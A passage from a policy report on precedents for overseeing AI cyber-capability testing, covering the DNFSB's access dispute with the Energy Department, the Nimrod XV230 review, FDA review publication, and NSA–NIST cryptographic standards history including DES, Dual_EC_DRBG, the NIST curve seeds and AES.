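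The board has also caused some of its own problems. Two outside assessments in 2018 found that quarrels among its members had damaged morale and made others doubt its work. By 2025 it had carried out most of the changes reviewers recommended.

### The dispute over access

The Energy Department first tried to limit the board's access in May 2018, with an internal directive called Order 140.1. The following spring, department officials twice kept the board's staff out of meetings at one site, according to Leone's *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order* (2019). GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that the order contained restrictions not in the law.

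Congress had already responded by strengthening the law in December 2019. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* now entitles the board to "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary. The secretary can deny information only to someone who lacks a clearance or does not need it for their duties. In 2022 the board and the department signed an agreement on how this access would work.

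The arrangement broke down within four years. In October 2025 the board reported that its staff had spent five months trying to discuss fire safety at an underground laboratory in Nevada. Meanwhile, officials conditionally approved an exemption from safety requirements, although the department's own experts had concluded that it was not technically justifiable. Patricia Lee, by then the board's only member, told Congress about the delay in January, when the secretary had not formally refused the board anything (Lee (2026), in *Report to Congress*).

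By July the department had explicitly denied eight requests. In a report to Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) called its access problems the most significant in its history. It had been unable to review the electrical testers that the Pantex plant in Texas relies on to protect nuclear explosive devices from stray electricity. Some of the refusals followed a memorandum that senior department officials had issued in March. The department gave these reasons for five of them:

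| What the board wanted | Why the department refused |
|---|---|
| To join a regular call about safety across the weapons sites | The call was only for the department's nuclear security staff and contractors |
| Weekly reports from the Y-12 plant | They contained discussions that came before a decision |
| To observe meetings on upgrading buildings and equipment | The discussions came before a decision and mostly concerned other kinds of facilities |
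| Technical reviews behind two safety exemptions at Pantex | The documents were for internal use |
| A schedule of nuclear experiments in Nevada | It went beyond the board's mission |

The department's claim that it can withhold discussions held before a decision is weak. Officials do sometimes need to discuss ideas privately, but the law forbids the board to publish such discussions, which would make little sense if Congress had not expected the board to receive them. The law does limit the board to defence nuclear facilities, and the department could argue that the board's staff did not need the experiment schedule for their duties, which would be a legal reason to refuse.

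The board has been poorly placed to resist. By law, only its chair or a member the chair designates can sign a subpoena, and it normally needs three members to vote. The GAO had warned that the board's authority would be limited with one member left. The board has been short of members partly because a 2019 law prevents most of them from staying after their terms end. Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*, which covered the board's July findings, said that Trump had not announced plans to nominate anyone. The board had also stopped posting its inspectors' routine reports while it worked with the department to review sensitive documents.

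Money was not the board's main problem, since Congress gave it $42 million for fiscal year 2026, over four times CAISI's appropriation, and the White House requested $45 million for 2027. Neugeboren (2026) reports in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the dispute was still open in late November. The department had meanwhile revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four others. A November letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asks the department's acting inspector general to investigate whether the changes weaken safety and federal oversight.

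The board worked for most of three decades. But a right of access, subpoena powers and a duty to answer were not enough once the energy secretary stopped cooperating and the president left the seats empty. None of the bills for CAISI would give it rights that strong against the NSA. A law for AI could avoid some of these weaknesses by letting members stay until the Senate confirms their successors. It could also make a recommendation about a faulty test take effect automatically unless the NSA rejected it in writing by the deadline, so that the NSA could not block it by staying silent.

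### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died, as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* recounts. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot pipe. This danger had been present in the design for decades.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who specialised in aviation, to find out who was responsible. His report of October 2009 made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Much of his criticism concerned the Nimrod's safety case, a document meant to identify an aircraft's hazards and show that someone has dealt with them. BAE Systems, which maintained the design, had drawn it up shortly before the accident. Haddon-Cave concluded that a carefully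 prepared safety case would have identified the danger.

The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. BAE did not tell the Ministry of Defence how many hazards it had left unresolved. QinetiQ was supposed to check the work independently but approved it without a proper check. The ministry's own team also failed to supervise the work. Haddon-Cave thought that years of cuts and reorganisation had distracted the ministry from safety. He named the individuals and organisations he held responsible.

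Haddon-Cave recommended that a single military authority, rather than the civilian aviation regulator, oversee airworthiness across all three services. It would report directly to the ministry's second most senior civil servant. Bob Ainsworth, the defence secretary, told Parliament in December 2009 that he would create one (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) opened on 1 April 2010, five months after the report. The MAA External Audit Panel checked its progress against Haddon-Cave's recommendations in 2012, and a second audit followed in 2014.

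This is the best precedent for leaving AI testing in the Defense Department and reforming it there. The new regulator kept people who understood military flying, but they no longer answered to the officers who needed the aircraft. Ministers could also make the change without a new law, although a later minister could reverse it just as easily. The US defense secretary could have the NSA's testers report to a senior Pentagon official outside the agency and hire outsiders to audit them every two years.

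The authority opened quickly, but there is less evidence that it made flying safer. Defence Equipment & Support, the part of the ministry that buys aircraft, credits the review with improving safety across the armed forces, but it is not a neutral source. Comparing accident rates before and after 2010 would not isolate the authority's effect either, because the air force also retired old aircraft, including the Nimrod, and its operations changed.

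The ministry had a strong reason to reform because its own crews had died in an accident it could not hide. Even so, Britain reformed only after 14 deaths and an investigation by an outsider who was free to publish what he found. If the NSA's benchmark missed a dangerous model, the victims might be hospitals, and people outside the agency might never connect the attack with the test. An AI tester would therefore need audits before anything went wrong.

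QinetiQ's failure could also happen with the outside auditors that AI companies have promised to hire under the White House accord. An auditor can be a separate company and still approve work it has barely examined. The companies could reduce this risk by publishing both the auditor's conclusion and a list of the tests it repeated itself.

### How the FDA publishes its reviews

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, has a lot of experience publishing reports that draw on companies' confidential information. A company that wants to sell a new drug must give the agency its trial results and details of how it makes the drug. FDA specialists in medicine, statistics, chemistry and other subjects then write their own reviews of the evidence.

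Under a 2007 law, the FDA must publish these reviews within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. It first removes trade secrets, such as the details of a manufacturing process, and other confidential commercial information. A doctor can still read how well the drug worked, what side effects patients had and why the agency's staff found the evidence convincing.

The law also requires a summary that covers serious disagreements, both with the company and among the reviewers, and how the agency resolved them. Once a scientific review is final, neither the reviewer nor the agency's managers can alter it. The managers can overrule the reviewer, but only in a separate document.

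CAISI could adopt that last rule even for classified reports. If the commerce secretary wanted to restrict a model that CAISI's testers considered safe, the rule would preserve their original assessment for Congress or a court to examine. Nothing comparable currently protects the testers' conclusions.

For many years the FDA was much less open about rejections, and the public usually had only the company's version. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 rejection letters with the companies' announcements and reported in the BMJ, a medical journal, that the announcements left out most of the agency's reasons. The FDA began publishing rejection letters in 2025, again with confidential information removed. AI companies also choose what to include from government tests in their system cards, which is a good reason for the government to publish its own account of bad results.

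The FDA has two advantages that an AI tester lacks. A company cannot sell a drug without FDA review, so it has to accept that the review will be published. An AI developer can refuse to join a voluntary testing programme if it dislikes the terms. A drug also stays much the same for years, which gives doctors time to use the review, whereas a developer may replace a model within months.

Drug reviews also involve different secrets, which mostly belong to the company and could be exploited mainly by its competitors. The FDA's methods would work well for an AI developer's own secrets, but FDA staff do not have to worry that a drug trial result will reveal to a foreign government what US intelligence agencies know. An AI agency would need cleared reviewers and a separate classified version for any part of a report that could reveal this.

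## The NSA and NIST in computer security standards

The closest precedent involves the same two agencies, the NSA and NIST. For about 50 years, both have helped decide how American civilians protect their computers and messages, and politicians have repeatedly had to settle which agency is in charge.

### The 1984 directive and the 1987 act

In September 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA authority over the security of civilian government computers as well as military ones. His directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), covered systems holding "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security. The NSA's director was to approve all standards for protecting these systems. The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was called until 1988, could issue only standards that a steering group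 approved. The president's national security adviser chaired that group, and the commerce secretary had no seat on it.

An NSA official later wrote in a memo that the agency had "engineered" the directive, according to EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*. EPIC, a privacy group critical of the NSA's role, got the memo under the Freedom of Information Act. In October 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued a second policy, the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*. EPIC writes that Poindexter extended the NSA's authority to computers outside government, although the policy's full title mentions only federal computers.

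The directive had some support outside the NSA. GAO, Congress's auditor, called it a positive step in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985). In *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), GAO told Congress that the directive already served much of the purpose of a new House bill. The bill's supporters also wanted better protection for civilian computers, but they did not want a military intelligence agency in charge of it.

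The U.S. Congress's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, which Reagan signed in January 1988, makes the Bureau of Standards responsible for developing security standards for federal computers, except classified systems and certain military and intelligence ones. The bureau must draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only to the extent that it decides they suit civilian systems. The president can reject or change a standard, but cannot delegate that power and must promptly notify two committees of Congress. The act therefore made the NSA an adviser to the civilian agency, which made the decisions. Order 14409 roughly reverses those roles for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models.

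### How later agreements shifted the balance

In 1989 the NSA and NIST signed an agreement that gave the NSA back some of its influence. They set up a working group, half chosen by each agency, to review NIST's security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and from there it could go to the president. NIST could not act on the matter until it was resolved.

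EPIC describes the agreement as an attempt to return NIST's authority to the NSA. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, was more cautious in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. He wrote that if the agreement gave the NSA an effective veto, this was inappropriate and possibly illegal.

In July 1990, President George H. W. Bush replaced Reagan's directive with one that limited the NSA's authority to national security systems. A privacy campaigner asked for the text that September, and the National Security Council (1992) took more than 18 months to agree to release part of it. A 2002 law still required NIST to consult the NSA. In 2010 the two agencies dropped the 60-day procedure but kept the review before publication.

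The NSA remained influential throughout. It designed the Digital Signature Standard, which let people sign electronic documents but not exchange the keys needed to encrypt messages. Steven Lipner, a Microsoft security executive who also contributed to the 2014 report, recalled speculation that the NSA had designed it this way to slow the spread of encryption. Nearly all companies used a rival method, RSA, which could do both.

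NIST also standardised a classified method of "escrowed" encryption, in which NIST and another government agency each held part of a master key so that police with a court order could listen to calls. Companies and some members of Congress strongly opposed the scheme, and it had ended by the early 2000s. The 1987 act had given NIST the authority to refuse both standards.

### The Data Encryption Standard

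The NSA had also given NIST good advice. In the mid-1970s NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, adapted an IBM cipher into the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The NSA suggested improvements to the cipher's "S-boxes", the tables that scramble a message, but nobody publicly explained the changes. Outsiders suspected that the new tables contained a hidden weakness.

The new S-boxes were in fact stronger. Well after the standard came out, academic researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then works out the key from the differences in the results. The new S-boxes resisted this method much better than those in IBM's earlier cipher. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, wrote in 1994 that IBM had known about the method too, and kept quiet after discussions with the NSA.

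The NSA also pushed for a shorter key. IBM's earlier cipher had a 128-bit key and the first proposal for DES had 64 bits, but the final version had only 56. Each bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so going from 64 bits to 56 made a brute-force search 256 times easier. Lipner points out that a shorter key suited the limited hardware of the 1970s. That is a good reason not to use 128 bits, but Felten knew of no technical reason to prefer 56 to 64, and NIST has no written record of the decision.

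Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, estimated from the growth in computing power that a 56-bit key was adequate only until 1977, the year the standard came out. NIST did not withdraw its support until 2004. Strong S-boxes and a short key would have suited the NSA well, since together they protected Americans from a clever attacker with modest computers but not from an agency with very large ones.

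### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways of generating them. The NSA had contributed one called Dual_EC_DRBG, which uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible.

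In simplified form, the generator works like this:

1. It starts with a secret number, s.
2. It multiplies Q by s and publishes most of the result's x-coordinate as its "random" output.
3. It multiplies P by s, and the x-coordinate of that result becomes the next secret number.

Suppose whoever chose the points P and Q picked a number d and set P = dQ. That person can recover the point sQ from one output. In one common version, the generator withholds only 16 bits of the x-coordinate, so there are at most 65,536 possibilities to try. Multiplying sQ by d, which nobody without d can do, gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and therefore the next secret number and every later output.

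The NSA supplied the points P and Q. In October 2004 NIST's staff asked a security company, Cygnacom, where the points had come from, and were told that the NSA had said not to discuss it. By 2005 members of the industry committee working on the same generator, including NIST, knew that it could contain a trapdoor. In 2006 researchers found that its output was not properly random. NIST could have fixed this by having the generator hold back more bits, which would also have made the trapdoor impractical, but the NSA said there was no need.

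NIST kept the generator partly because the Defense Department was already using it. Preneel finds this argument very weak, because two computers can communicate well with different random number generators. NIST let companies create their own points, but a product had to include the NSA's points to pass government validation. After two researchers publicly demonstrated the possible trapdoor in 2007, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number.

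In September 2013, news reports based on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden said that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to insert a backdoor into the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. The documents described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from its draft standard. More than 50 validated products had included it, though NIST did not know how many customers had used it. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) mentions industry fears that the affair was hurting American technology companies.

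The evidence that the NSA built a trapdoor is strong but circumstantial. Felten thought it "highly likely", and Ron Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a co-inventor of RSA, thought it almost certain. Lipner saw no clear signs of deliberate sabotage in what NIST told the reviewers. The reviewers had not seen the original correspondence between the agencies, which the NSA was still clearing for release, and nobody from the NSA came to their main meeting.

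### What the reviewers recommended

Felten, Lipner, Preneel and Rivest were among seven outside experts who assessed NIST's work in 2014. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology used their assessments and concluded that NIST could keep asking the NSA for advice, but had to be able to judge and reject that advice. The committee recommended that NIST hire more specialists, hold open competitions where possible, and ask for changes to the required consultation with the NSA if the requirement hindered good standards.

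The experts had more specific suggestions:

- Rivest wanted NIST to ask the NSA whether it knew of problems in any existing standard. If the NSA refused to answer, NIST should plan to replace every standard the agency had significantly influenced, unless there was an acceptable proof of its security.
- Preneel wanted a public record of everything the NSA contributed, and ideally an end to the legal duty to consult it.
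- Ellen Richey, who managed risk at Visa, suggested treating the NSA like any adviser with a conflict of interest. NIST could disclose which parts of a standard came from the agency, get a second review of them, and exclude the agency from the final decision on those parts.
- Lipner would let NIST use a classified NSA evaluation, as long as it also published an unclassified one that reached consistent results.

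Lipner's rule would adapt well to AI. CAISI could test a model with unclassified tasks while the NSA used classified ones, and the two agencies would have to investigate if their results differed. The rule would not catch every mistake, because a model might be good at one set of tasks and poor at the other.

NIST (2015) accepted much of the advice. It directed another $6 million to cryptography, more than half of CAISI's current annual appropriation. It promised to disclose all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented disclosure, and began to revise its agreement with the NSA. It also created an appeals process, which could consider whether NIST had followed its procedures but not the quality of the standard.

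### The unexplained numbers

Dual_EC_DRBG also made people more suspicious of an older NSA contribution. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves that now help secure much of the web. The NSA had generated each of the main ones from a "seed", a long number that a public formula turns into a curve. Anyone could check that a seed produced its curve, but the NSA did not explain where the seeds came from.

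Critics worried that the NSA knew of a secret weakness in some curves and had tried seeds until it found one that produced a weak curve. If one curve in a million were weak, Felten wrote, finding a weak one would take about a million attempts. The best available explanation for the seeds comes from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, who reportedly said that they came from a joke phrase like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but he could not remember the exact words.

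In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to whoever could explain where the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity. A team from Anthropic claimed the prize in October 2026 and chose to give it to charity. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that the NSA's program had started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock and taken 20 bytes at a time until it found a suitable curve, so the seeds did not come from a phrase. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, came from a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing his own program to check the result.

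The NSA could still have chosen a convenient starting time, but there were only about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. Even if it could choose among the first 16 suitable curves from each starting time, it had only about a billion options. The most worrying attack experts had proposed needed about a trillion times as many. A billion would have been enough to find a weakness that affects one curve in a million, but academic researchers would probably have discovered such a common flaw by now. About half of the suitable seeds were never published, a small puzzle that nobody has explained.

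The secret was therefore probably harmless, and the NSA may have lost its records. Most specialists had trusted the curves anyway, but Valsorda thinks the speculation damaged confidence in good encryption. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, also says the missing explanation eroded trust. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, considers the suspicion reasonable, given what the NSA did with Dual_EC_DRBG. The answer has come as the world prepares to replace these curves with quantum-resistant methods.

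The NSA could easily avoid a similar mystery about its threshold for covered frontier models by writing down how it chose the threshold, dating the record, and giving a sealed copy to another agency. The record could stay classified, but investigators could check it if developers later suspected that the NSA had chosen the threshold to catch a particular company.

### The Advanced Encryption Standard

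NIST chose the replacement for DES much more openly. In 1997 it invited cryptographers from any country to propose a cipher and explain their design. It accepted 15 candidates, and the entrants and other researchers spent about two years publicly looking for weaknesses in them. In 2000 NIST selected a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published it the following year as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

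The NSA reviewed the AES finalists, but NIST chose the winner. The NSA later approved AES for protecting classified information. Rivest, whose own cipher was a losing finalist, called AES "perhaps the jewel" of NIST's cryptographic standards. AES has held up well for 25 years, and the attack that Anthropic published in July 2026 works only on a weakened version.

AI testers could copy only part of this process. A cipher can be public because its security depends on the user's key, but a published test becomes less useful if a developer trains a model on it. NIST could hold an open competition for the best way to score hacking tests or build practice networks, and the NSA could write secret tasks to use with the winning entries. NIST would have to work faster than it did on AES, which took more than four years, because a hacking benchmark can become too easy for new models within weeks.

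### What legal separation achieved

The 1987 act gave NIST the independence to run the AES competition and to drop Dual_EC_DRBG. Under Reagan's directive, the director of the NSA would have had to approve the new cipher and could have objected to a revised standard that left out the NSA's own generator. The act also left NIST, a civilian agency, responsible for the mistake of standardizing that generator, and NIST responded with a public review that was unusually frank about its failures.

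But NIST could reject the NSA's advice only if it knew when the advice was bad. When NIST adopted Dual_EC_DRBG, it had no elliptic-curve expert on staff, and the people who worked on the standard were busy with other projects. Outside researchers warned NIST about both problems with the generator, but it still deferred to the NSA.

A law that let CAISI overrule the NSA on AI tests would face the same difficulty. Outsiders would also be less able to help, because they could not see the classified tasks. Rivest suggested that NIST start with a team of about 40 cryptographers, or at least two for each standard. CAISI may have no more than about 40 technical staff for everything it tests.
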